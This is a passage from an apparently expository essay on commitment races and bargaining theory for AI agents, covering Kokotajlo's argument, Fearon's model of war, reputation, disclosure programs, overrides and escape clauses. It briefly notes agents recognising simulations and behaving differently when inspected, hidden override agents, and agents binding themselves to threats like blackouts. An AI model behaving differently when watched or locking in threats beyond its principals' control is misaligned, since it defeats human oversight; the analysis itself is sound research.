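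The parties may not want to shorten the delay in learning of each other's commitments. Schelling observed that a bargainer who is known to be out of reach has an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment cannot deter it. An AI that visibly ignores messages leaves it to its rival to avoid a conflict. If both do this, neither will learn of the other's commitment in time to hold back.

### The commitment races argument

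Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the pressure to commit early could be widespread among advanced AIs that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it makes threats when it expects the target to give in. The first agent to commit can therefore control much of what the others do once they learn of the commitment. This gives each agent a reason to commit before it has learned much about the others, and commitments made without knowledge of each other can be incompatible.

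Committing "first" here means committing before knowing what the rival will commit to, whatever the order in time. An agent that works out a rival's commitment in advance, for instance by studying its code, has the same reason to yield as one that has heard the commitment announced. Thinking about a rival can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position, but it is also how the agent would discover that its own intended commitment was a mistake. Kokotajlo claims that the risk of a weaker position will push agents to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise, even if they are cleverer than people.

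Two parties can lock in incompatible demands even if neither is greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, where that solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of electricity, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives 50 units to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, or two thirds of what each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, perhaps years before they met, they claim about 117 units in total and each regards the other as the bully.

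Kokotajlo argues that AIs might end up in fights like this even though people rarely do. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do it by altering its code. AIs might also find it easier to make believable threats, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, but says the stakes justify much more thought.

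### Whether capable agents would have to race

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, disputes that AIs must rush to commit. It considers superintelligent AIs that bargain by simulating one another across great distances. The post argues that such an AI can take as long as it likes to choose its commitment, provided it hasn't yet looked at its rival's and doesn't use so much computing power on the decision that nobody else could simulate it. Each AI could therefore commit to a carefully chosen demand for close to half of what is at stake, along with a measured response in case the two demands overlap.

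In the post's example, both sides claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so with an overlap of two points they lose six points in total instead of the whole pie. However, the loss grows quickly with the overlap. Under the same rule, two AIs that had each locked in a demand for 60% would get 20% each, and at about 67% they would get nothing.

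The post's author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An AI could add an exception to the rule, under which it yields to any rival that became immovable before learning of the exception. This would avoid fights with such rivals without encouraging others to become immovable, since the exception doesn't apply to anyone influenced by it. But if AIs reason this way, becoming immovable early is an advantage after all. The author now defends a weaker claim, that the rule would keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

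The post's reply also depends on each side being able to decide when to look. Two neighbouring states with agents defending their power grids can't do that, because each will hear the other's announcement whether it wants to or not. The state that announces first can therefore still gain by it.

A second reply is that capable agents could make their commitments depend on one another's. Each AI might demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because if an AI is known to back down, its rival has a reason to make a high unconditional demand. Suppose two conditional AIs get 50% each, two unconditional AIs get nothing, and when one of each kind meet, the unconditional AI gets 60% and the conditional one gets 40%. These payoffs match the original 60% game, with "conditional" replacing "flexible". An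 AI would still choose the unconditional demand if it thought there was less than a 20% chance that its rival had done the same.

An agent could also punish an unfair offer by refusing it, even when refusing leaves it worse off, as a comment on the April 2025 post argues. It can make high demands unprofitable without refusing every time. If it accepts a demand for 60% slightly less than five times in six, the demand yields less than 50% on average, which is worse than asking for half. This deters a rival that predicts the refusals before it commits, but not one that has already committed. The two may also disagree about what is fair. In the electricity example, A believes that B deserves 33 units, so A would have to refuse B's request for 50 at least a third of the time, even though B considers the request reasonable.

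DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. That seems about right. Those arguments describe what careful agents could do, but don't establish that every agent would do it before binding itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AIs, or the people overseeing them, will hastily make crude commitments that rule out better arrangements later. It is also unsure whether general progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. An irrevocable commitment made by a less capable system would also bind its more capable successors.

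### More than two parties

*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) extends the theory to three or more parties. At the start of each round, every party can declare the minimum share it requires in return for its vote. Each declaration has a fixed probability of binding for that round. If it fails to bind, Miettinen and Vanberg say that it has a loophole. For example, a government might justify its position in climate talks by its low emissions per head, then lose that justification when new data show higher emissions. A randomly chosen party then proposes a division, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, a new round begins, and the delay makes any eventual deal worth less.

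Under a unanimity rule there is always an equilibrium with costly delay, in which every party makes the most aggressive demand it can, betting that everyone else's commitment will fail. No party gains by moderating its demand, because the others would still block a deal. If *n* parties do this and each commitment binds with probability *q*, they reach a deal in a given round only if at most one commitment binds, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ + *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. With two parties, the probability of a deal is 1 − *q*², so the probability of conflict is *q*², which matches Ellingsen and Miettinen's result.

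| Parties | Chance of a deal in a round if commitments bind half the time | Chance if they bind 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 19% | 0.05% |

Three parties whose commitments each bind 90% of the time would need about 36 rounds on average to reach agreement. In the model, they can try again after a clash because their commitments expire. If the commitments were irrevocable, they would have no further rounds after the first clash.

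Unanimity can also produce immediate agreement on moderate demands, but only if commitments are reliable enough. When a party's commitment fails, it will settle for less than it demanded, and another party could have taken the difference by demanding more. The more often commitments fail, the more tempting it is to make a high demand. Larger groups offer more such opportunities, so they need more reliable commitments to keep everyone's demands moderate. As in the two-party case, reliable commitments make a good outcome possible but also make the bad one far worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, adds that unanimity is particularly damaging when there are long gaps between sessions.

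Delay disappears under any voting rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all votes but one. Suppose three parties need two votes to pass a deal and each insists on 40%. The proposer needs only one of the other two votes, so a party that asked for 39% would be sure of a place in the deal. The parties undercut one another until nobody gains by committing, and they agree in the first round. Miettinen and Vanberg connect this to complaints about unanimity in bodies such as the European Union and NATO, where Turkey's public stance on the Finnish and Swedish membership bids looked to observers like an attempt to extract concessions.

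A drawback of majority rule is that the majority can approve a deal that leaves a member worse off than no deal would. Majority rule also works only where the others can go ahead without the party that demands too much, so it cannot resolve a two-party dispute, where both parties must agree. In the model, a party left out of the deal gets nothing and does no harm. If an AI agent were bound to black out a city unless it received 60% of a resource, a coalition could outvote it, but the vote would not prevent the blackout.

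## Theory of private information: committed demands against unknown resolve

A single binding demand can also end in breakdown if the party making it does not know how much the other side will bear before giving in.

### Why rational parties fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asks why states ever fight when fighting is costly. Both sides would gain by agreeing beforehand on the division a war is likely to produce, because they would keep what the war would have destroyed. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. If each wins half the time, and fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.2, a fight is worth 0.4 to A and 0.3 to B. Both therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.7. Fearon shows that such a range always exists if the parties can divide what they are disputing and neither likes gambling for its own sake.

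They miss it, he argues, mainly because each side's resolve is private and each has a reason to misstate it. A cannot learn B's resolve by asking, because a B that dreads a fight will claim not to, hoping for a smaller demand. If B can say anything without penalty and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A demands the same whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning changed little in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, but it convinces by creating a real risk of war, which a state with little resolve would hesitate to take.

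### The cost of a demand that cannot change

Suppose A knows only that B's cost of fighting lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely. A makes one binding demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 0.5 + *t*, B does better to fight when its cost is below *t*, which has probability *t*/0.4. A gets 0.4 from a fight and 0.5 + *t* from acceptance, so on average it expects

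0.5 + 0.75*t* − 2.5*t*².

This is largest when *t* is 0.15. A's best demand is therefore 0.65, and B refuses it 37.5% of the time.

| A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A could avoid any risk by demanding 0.5, but it gains 0.056 on average by demanding 0.65 instead. B loses more than A gains, because its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.378. A would gamble less if its own cost of fighting were higher, and not at all if that cost were 0.4 or more.

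When B refuses A's demand for 0.65, A learns that B's cost is below 0.15. If A could then make a second and final demand, its best choice would be 0.525, which B would refuse only if its cost were below 0.025. The chance of a fight would fall from 37.5% to about 6%, and allowing a third demand, for 0.5, would eliminate it. An agent bound to its first demand learns the same thing from the refusal but has to fight anyway.

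That calculation assumes that B treats each demand as final. If B expects a lower demand to follow, it will hold out for it. For example, a B with a cost of 0.2 would accept a final demand of 0.65 and keep 0.35, but it would refuse if it expected to keep 0.475 by waiting. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, apply this reasoning to a model in which the parties fight between offers. If only the cost of fighting is private and new offers can follow quickly, the war ends almost immediately, on terms close to what the toughest possible B would accept. In the example, A would get about 0.5.

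So A has a selfish reason to bind itself. Being unable to lower its demand raises A's payoff by 0.056 and lowers B's by 0.122, and fights destroy the difference of 0.066.

Critics of Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it model object that real states can make counteroffers. In the 1911 Agadir crisis, Germany first demanded the whole of the French Congo but peacefully settled for much less. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, find that when both sides can make offers and the state that wants change is patient enough, some equilibria carry no risk of war, though others do. They conclude that private information leads to war only when combined with another factor, such as a leader who may soon lose office, slow communications, or tactics that lock the parties in. An irrevocable AI commitment is a tactic of that last kind, so Fearon's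 model fits a bound agent fairly well, even if it may describe diplomats poorly.

A's gain also depends on judging B correctly, and language models often misjudge opponents in simulated crises. Suppose B's cost lies between 0 and 0.2, but A still thinks it could be as high as 0.4. A demands 0.65, B refuses 75% of the time, and A ends up with 0.46 on average, less than it would have had by asking for half. If A could revise its demand, it would discover the mistake from B's refusal.

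Fights are harder to avoid when B's strength is private information, even if both sides stay flexible. Fearon and Jin find that wars can then last for years, however quickly the parties can make offers. A's own prospects in the war are worse if B is strong, and neither side wants to reveal weakness by conceding, so the information has to come from the fighting. In many small insurgencies, the rebels cannot overthrow the government, but nobody knows whether the government can crush them. Suppose weak rebels have a 20% chance of being crushed each year, strong ones have none, and the government at first thinks the two equally likely. If the rebels are still there after five years, the probability that they are strong is about 75%. In the model, a government may go a long time without making any serious offer and then suddenly switch to one the rebels are sure to accept, which an agent bound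 to its opening demand would never do.

### Bluffers among the truly committed

So far we have assumed that B knows A is bound. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study what happens when neither side is sure whether the other is bound. Each party may be an *obstinate type*, which never accepts less than its demand, or a flexible type pretending to be obstinate. The demands are incompatible, so each side waits for the other to give in. Waiting leaves both worse off because each would rather have its share sooner.

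Suppose both sides demand 0.6, payoffs lose value at a rate of 0.1 per period, and each side has a 5% chance of being obstinate. A flexible party that gives in now gets 0.4. If it waits a little longer, it loses value at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4, but it gains an extra 0.2 if the other side gives in first. These balance when the other side concedes at a rate of

0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per period.

In equilibrium both sides concede at this rate. If one conceded faster, the other would wait, and if one conceded more slowly, the other would concede at once.

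Only flexible parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. After −ln(0.05)/0.2 periods, or about 15, every flexible party has conceded and any party still holding out is certain to be obstinate. Two obstinate parties never agree, but they meet in only one dispute in 400. Delay is the more common loss. A flexible party expects 0.4, compared with 0.5 from an immediate even split. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that people in the laboratory do imitate obstinate types.

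Abreu and Gul focus on cases where obstinacy is rare. In their full model, where each side first picks which demand to imitate, delay disappears as the obstinate share approaches zero. They add that the share need not be tiny in practice, and it could be large if principals deploy bound agents. The table keeps both demands at 0.6 and raises the obstinate share on both sides.

| Obstinate share on each side | Last concession by a flexible party | Chance that both are obstinate | Flexible party expects | Obstinate party expects |
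|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | period 15 | 0.25% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20% | period 8 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 50% | period 3.5 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 90% | period 0.5 | 81% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

As bound agents become more common, flexible ones stop bluffing sooner, but permanent deadlock becomes much more likely, rising with the square of the bound agents' share, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. A principal loses almost nothing by having a bound agent instead of a bluffing one when bound agents are rare, but when half of all agents are bound, it would do far better with a flexible agent that others might take for a bound one. The table treats deadlock as worth zero to each side. If deadlock triggered a threat, the bound side would do even worse.

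Yet each side can gain by binding a larger share of its agents than the other. Suppose 20% of A's agents are bound and only 5% of B's. If both sides conceded at the usual rate, an A agent still holding out would be known to be bound by period 8, while a B agent might still be flexible. A flexible B agent would then concede immediately, and A's flexible agents, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly before. In the only equilibrium, B concedes at the very start 75% of the time. A's flexible agents then expect 0.55 instead of 0.40, because the larger share of bound agents makes their demands more credible. If B responds by binding 20% of its own agents, flexible agents on both sides are back at 0.40, and permanent deadlock is 16 times as likely as when both shares were 5%.

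### When the target misreads the commitment

A commitment is especially dangerous when the target thinks it is a bluff. In the earlier example, suppose that A is bound to its demand of 0.65, but B thinks there is only a 50% chance of this and that an unbound A would lower its demand to 0.5. B now refuses if its cost of fighting is below 0.3, so the chance of a fight doubles from 37.5% to 75%. If B thinks the chance that A is bound is below 37.5%, it refuses whatever its cost, and A always has to fight.

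Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight doubt can do more damage than this, because the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the move with slight noise. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a simple game in which this happens, with the leader's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
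|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes the tough move** | 4.8, 2.4 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| **Leader makes the ordinary move** | 6.4, 3.2 | 3.2, 4.8 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader makes the tough move, the follower yields, and the leader gets 4.8. Suppose instead that the follower sees only a report that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader has made the tough move will dismiss any report to the contrary as an error, and yield. But then the leader can get 6.4 by switching to the ordinary move, so the follower has no grounds for being certain. If neither player chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for the leader to make the ordinary move and the follower to resist, which gives the leader 3.2.

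*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that if players can randomize, the game also has an equilibrium that stays close to the original outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader makes the tough move 99% of the time. The follower always yields after a report of the tough move and yields about half the time after a report of the ordinary one. Because the follower now takes reports of the ordinary move seriously, the leader can't cheat safely, and its expected payoff is about 4.78. Huck and Müller's experiment with students favours van Damme and Hurkens. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders made the tough move in the last of five rounds. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 in the first round to 14 in the last.

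How far Bagwell's argument applies to a threat depends on whether the threatener would like to cheat. A driver in Chicken who expects the other to swerve wants to go straight anyway, so the argument does not apply to that case. A government with a grid-defence agent is more like Huck and Müller's leader, because if its neighbour takes the binding for granted, the government would do better to install a secret override and avoid the harm from false triggers. The neighbour therefore has to keep checking for an override.

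However, checking whether a leader has committed may take time, money or effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if observing the leader's move takes even a little of these, fully rational players end up with the same outcome as if the move were invisible. A follower that already knows what it will find won't bother to check, so the leader has no reason to commit. The result weakens if players sometimes make mistakes, because checking is then worthwhile.

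### Disclosure between AI agents

AI agents might be able to prove their resolve in ways that people cannot. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that AGIs (AI systems with broad human-level abilities or better) could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied about what commitments were in place. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

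A successor of that kind would address another of Fearon's causes of war, the inability to credibly promise restraint. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. If Stalin had been able to bind himself to demand nothing further, Finland might have accepted.

Plain disclosure gives the other side information it can exploit. If B proved its cost to an unbound A, A would demand 0.5 plus that cost and leave B no better off than fighting. If B's cost were 0.3, it would keep 0.2, when it could have kept 0.35 by staying silent. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. The country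 may therefore keep them out and end up in a war that the proof would have prevented.

Their solution is a program that discloses private information only to a counterpart whose own program is committed to using it in an agreed way. Suppose A's program is bound to demand 0.5 plus half of B's proven cost, capped at 0.65, and B's program reveals the cost only after confirming this. Then the two never fight, A's average payoff rises from 0.556 to 0.594, and B, whatever its cost, does at least as well as it did against the fixed demand of 0.65. A is still irrevocably committed, but to a rule that sets its demand according to B's cost.

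DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it, including outcomes with no waste. The proof assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure and that the parties start with the same beliefs about what each might be hiding. It shows that a good outcome can be stable, but not that the parties will settle on it. The basic construction relies on exact matching between programs, though DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a less brittle version.

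The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that strategic pressures early in AGI development could lead to conflict despite these abilities. For instance, a commitment race might leave agents no time to build a safe way to inspect each other.

### Whether the code shown is the code running

An inspector also needs to know that the program it received is the one that will act. A government could hand over a harmless copy and run something else, or run the disclosed program alongside a hidden one that takes over during a crisis. Testing the copy in a simulation may not help if the agent can recognise the simulation and behave differently. Access to the machine running the agent would be better evidence, but it could expose the agent to sabotage and would reveal nothing about copies stored elsewhere. Work on open-source games mostly assumes that each player receives the other's real code.

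DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that the abilities they describe were beyond current systems. Secure hardware now offers a limited version. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who cannot show an idea to a buyer without risking its theft. Both parties send AI agents to negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor designed to keep outsiders from reading or altering what runs there. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the program running there releases a binding agreement if the agents reach a deal and otherwise deletes what they told each other. The guarantee holds only if the hardware and the program are as secure as the parties assume.

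Rival states would find that assumption harder to accept than an inventor and an investor would, because one of the states may have designed the chip or know how to break it. The hardware also protects only what happens inside it. A grid-defence agent could prove which program it was running in the protected processor, but not that its government had no second agent connected to the same switches. The agent's code also would not show how long the country could manage without power, which is the part of the country's resolve that a rival most wants to know.

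## Theory of partial commitment: escape clauses and cheaper ways to carry out a threat

A government that wants a believable threat has options between a bluff and an irrevocable commitment. It can let someone cancel the threat, attach a penalty to cancelling, or arrange for the threat to do less damage if carried out. How far it can soften the threat depends on how much punishment the target still expects.

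### Overrides that leave the deterrent standing

Suppose the government in the power-grid example gives a duty officer an override channel. The officer cancels a share *v* of the blackouts that would follow real break-ins and a share *w* of those that would follow false triggers. With *h*, *a*, *D* and *g* as before (detection rate, false-trigger rate, damage and the neighbour's gain), the threat still deters if

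[*h*(1 − *v*) − *a*(1 − *w*)]*D* ≥ *g*.

The table uses *h* = 0.9, *a* = 1%, *D* = 100 and *g* = 50, so the left side must be at least 50.

| | *v* | *w* | Left side | False executions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 89 | 1% |
| Discerning officer | 40% | 95% | 54 | 0.05% |
| Slightly softer officer | 50% | 95% | 45 | 0.05% |
| Officer who cancels almost everything | 95% | 95% | 4 | 0.05% |

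The discerning officer cuts false executions by a factor of 20, and the threat still deters the neighbour because the irrevocable version was much stronger than necessary. The officer could cancel up to 44% of genuine executions before the neighbour had a reason to break in. If the neighbour's gain were 85 instead of 50, that limit would fall to about 5%. The government could compensate for an officer who cancels too many genuine executions by making a bigger threat (raising *D* to 112 would be enough in the third row), but any false execution the officer failed to cancel would then do more harm.

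The override can also make a commitment worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. At a false-trigger rate of 2% a year, the threatening government in the earlier example lost 10.8 a year by committing. With the discerning officer, it would gain 11.6 a year if break-ins stayed at 1% a year, and it would still gain from committing as long as they stayed below about 2.6%.

All this depends on the officer being much better than chance at telling real break-ins from false ones. That takes time and independent evidence, but the operators in the 2003 missile-defence case had only one minute.

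### Pleading, stalling and faking an error

A neighbour that knows about the officer will try to raise *v*. After breaking in, it can claim that the sensors failed, ask for time to investigate, or plant a faulty relay for the officer to find. In the example, if the officer would cancel 40% of genuine executions anyway, even tricks that worked in just over about 7% of the remaining cases would make breaking in worthwhile. If a guilty neighbour could imitate an innocent one perfectly, *v* would equal *w*, as in the last row of the table.

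The government could tell the officer to ignore the neighbour and look only at evidence the neighbour cannot tamper with, such as sealed logs from the government's own equipment. That keeps *v* low but also lowers *w*, because an innocent neighbour may hold the records that would clear it.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the officer doesn't answer. If silence cancels the blackout, the neighbour can break in and avoid it by jamming the line. If the blackout goes ahead without an answer, jamming gains the neighbour nothing, but a storm that takes down the line during a false alarm could black out a city. Going ahead is better for deterrence, but cancelling is safer if the neighbour is innocent.

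### Putting a price on escape

Another way to discourage abuse is to attach a penalty to cancelling. Trade agreements do this with escape clauses, which let a country suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains these clauses as a response to political uncertainty, since a government signing a trade deal can't foresee how hard its own industries will later press for protection. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the deal achieves nothing, but if it is too large, a government under severe pressure abandons the deal. In the model, countries bargain over the penalty beforehand and settle on a moderate one.

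The same logic applies to a threat. Suppose a blackout would do the threatening government 1,000 units of harm. After a real break-in, it would also bring 400 units of benefit, for instance by wrecking equipment the neighbour would use in its next attack. Cancelling the blackout is worth 1,000 after a false trigger and 600 after a genuine one. If the government puts the probability that the trigger is genuine at *π*, the expected value of cancelling is 1,000 − 400*π*.

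| Price of cancelling | When the government cancels |
|---|---|
| Below 600 | Always |
| 700 | When it is less than 75% sure the trigger is genuine |
| 900 | When it is less than 25% sure |
| Above 1,000 | Never |

The threat is a bluff if the penalty for backing out is very small, and irrevocable in practice if the penalty is very large. In between, the penalty works like a standard of proof that the government sets in advance and applies once it has the evidence.

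This works only if punishing the guilty is worth something when the time comes. Carrying out Schelling's threats of mutual harm, however, helps nobody. Without the benefits worth 400, cancelling would be worth 1,000 whether the trigger was false or genuine, so no price could separate the two. The clause would then have to demand proof of an error as well as payment.

A country that invokes the main escape clause of the world trading system must compensate the exporters it hurts or accept equivalent retaliation, and its industries must document their injury. Governments rarely use the clause. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, count 416,156 products across 106 members of the World Trade Organization. Governments opened safeguard cases on 0.39% of them and adopted safeguards on 0.16%. These low figures don't show that emergencies are rare, because for more than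 half of the products the tariff was below the agreed ceiling, so the government could raise it without using an escape clause.

Economists have proposed a similar arrangement for central banks. A government that promises low inflation will later be tempted to break its promise, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Such a banker responds too little to economic shocks. If the government can dismiss the banker at some loss to itself, the banker gives way when a shock is extreme enough to make dismissal likely. An AI agent could similarly stand down whenever it predicted that its principal would accept the loss from stopping it. The principal would then seldom need to intervene before the agent acted, but the agent would have to predict the principal's decisions accurately.

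### What could serve as the price for an AI agent

The obvious penalty for using the override is the loss of a deposit, held in a self-executing contract that would destroy it. Paying the deposit to the neighbour instead, as trade rules would suggest, would reward the neighbour for breaking in and then persuading someone to use the override. Paying it to a third party would give that party a reason to cause false alarms. In the example, the deposit would also have to be worth between 600 and 1,000, nearly as much as the blackout would cost the government.

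A waiting period might be less wasteful. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, find that making countries wait before they reuse an escape clause can raise welfare. Suppose an override locks for ten years after each use. The neighbour could still fool the officer into using it, but only once in that time. With a false-trigger rate of 1% a year, the chance of two or more false triggers in a given decade is about 0.4%, so the government would seldom need the override while it was locked.

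Cancelling could also delete the agent, leaving the government without a deterrent until it had built a replacement and let the neighbour inspect it. The more dangerous the neighbour, the more the government loses by cancelling. That discourages it from sparing a real attacker out of pity, but it also makes a frightened government reluctant to stop an attack on an innocent neighbour.

Rosendorff and Milner argue that a country that uses an escape clause will accept the penalty voluntarily to preserve its reputation for future dealings. A government facing a catastrophe may not expect any future dealings, so the penalty for an AI agent's use of an escape clause would have to be automatic.

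### When backing down has a known or a fading cost

Bargaining theorists have studied penalties of this kind as revocation costs. In Crawford's model, the parties do not know these costs when they make their demands, and bargaining can break down. Dutta, extending a 1996 model by Muthoo, assumes that both sides know the costs and that a larger concession costs more. In Dutta's model, A and B divide a pie. Each point A concedes from its demand costs it *k*₁ points, and each point B concedes costs it *k*₂. If neither side randomises, they always agree, and B's share divided by A's lies between *k*₂/(1 + *k*₁) and (1 + *k*₂)/*k*₁.

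| A's cost per point conceded | B's cost per point conceded | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 48% to 52% |
| 3 | 1 | 60% to 80% |
| 30 | 10 | 73% to 76% |

A party gets more if backing down would hurt it more, so each side has a reason to increase that harm. But demanding too much backfires, because the other side then gains too little from backing down to do so. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing 100 points, and each is penalized one point for every point it concedes. If A demands 80, B could ask for 20, but it does better to ask for 50. If B then gave in, it would get 20 points minus a penalty of 30, which is worse than no deal. If A gave in, it would get 50 minus a penalty of 30, which is better than no deal. A therefore gives in, and B gets 50.

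The parties can reach agreement again in this model because the costs of backing down are finite, known to both sides and larger for larger concessions. Code that nobody can amend makes the cost infinite, and a rival that cannot inspect the code does not know the cost. Dutta notes that when the parties can keep making offers after a clash, Leventoğlu and Tarar find that they avoid waste completely only in the limit of perfect patience.

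Commitments might instead bind only occasionally. In May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, ruled out backing down on pensions and labour law, but in July he accepted terms that crossed almost all of his government's red lines in return for an €86 billion rescue. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why a leader would announce red lines that few people believe. In Tatur's model, each side's commitment has a small chance of binding. The two sides make slightly incompatible demands and almost always compromise somewhere between them, so an opening position affects the compromise even though it rarely binds.

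When these chances are small, the split depends on their ratio rather than their size. If both sides went from a 10% chance of being bound to a 1% chance, they would divide the pie in much the same way, but the probability that both were bound would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Rivals could therefore loosen their agents' commitments together and give up very little. However, each side would gain by loosening its own agent's commitment less than it had promised.

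Commitments can also lapse. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2014 model, both sides commit to incompatible offers and agree once one of the commitments lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly. If each has a 10% chance of lapsing every month, the first lapses after about five months on average, and if the chance is 50%, after about six weeks. Commitments that can lapse therefore cause delay instead of permanent deadlock. That is a great improvement when the parties lose only time, but it doesn't help if the agent carries out its threat at the first refusal.

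### Commitments that start out tentative

The two AIs that each locked in 60% of a resource could have avoided their clash if neither commitment had become final until both were visible. One proposal would build this delay into the system where agents register their commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body. Agents could withdraw any commitment within a fixed period, after which it would become final.

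Suppose the period is two hours and each AI needs one hour to verify the other's move. A registers its demand at noon, and B, unaware of this, registers one a minute later. By about one o'clock both can see that the demands conflict. Before its own deadline, each submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand, which the system opens only after that deadline. Because B registered second, it may make its decision depend on A's, so it can choose to withdraw unless A does. A keeps its demand and gets 60%, and B gets 40%.

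The seals prevent a second race, in which both AIs would hurry to prove that they would never withdraw. If A could prove this at five past twelve, it would be as firmly committed as before. The rules therefore let anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment, which makes revealing it dangerous.

B may still keep its demand, perhaps to build a reputation for never yielding, in which case moving first is still an advantage. An agent could also get around the seals by announcing its decision and having a trusted intermediary submit it. The biggest difficulty is that agents can commit themselves outside the system. The scheme works only if those commitments are harder to believe or more expensive, and a state that wants to move first has a strong reason to look for one that is just as believable and no more expensive.

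### Threats that leave something to chance

A threatener can also commit only partly, by creating a risk of disaster without fully controlling whether the disaster happens. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never start a war on purpose may be willing to run a small risk of one, so a threat to create that risk can be easier to believe than a threat to start a war.

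In the override example, suppose that after every trigger the agent draws a random number and carries out the blackout with probability *q*. The threat deters if *q*(*h* − *a*)*D* ≥ *g*, so *q* has to be at least 56%. At 56%, this is equivalent to an override that cancels 44% of executions, whether genuine or false. False executions then happen in 0.56% of years, about eleven times as often as with the discerning officer. But the neighbour has nobody to plead with and gains nothing by faking an error.

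A lottery is more useful when the threat is too big to scale down. If a strike would do damage of 10,000 instead of 100, a 0.56% chance of carrying it out deters equally well. The neighbour's expected loss from false triggers is also the same, but the strikes are much rarer and do much more damage.

Schelling was especially interested in risks that build up during a crisis and that the other side can end by giving way, such as armies on alert close to each other. If an alert carries a 2% chance of accidental war each day, the chance of war over 30 days is about 45%. An AI agent could make such a risk exact and open to inspection, which no general can do. But if the random draw called for carrying out the threat, the agent would have to do so even though both sides would then want to stop it, so a lottery still requires a binding commitment. Any sensor errors would add to the risk the government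 had chosen.

### Keeping the demand and cutting the cost of conflict

Overrides and lotteries reduce how often an agent carries out its threat. A safe Pareto improvement instead reduces the harm done when bargaining fails, without changing the parties' demands. It is a change to how they bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who delegate their decisions to representatives.

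In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army and demand the desert. If both demand it, they fight. The countries could tell their commissions to send an unarmed leader instead of an army, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the new instructions |
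|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
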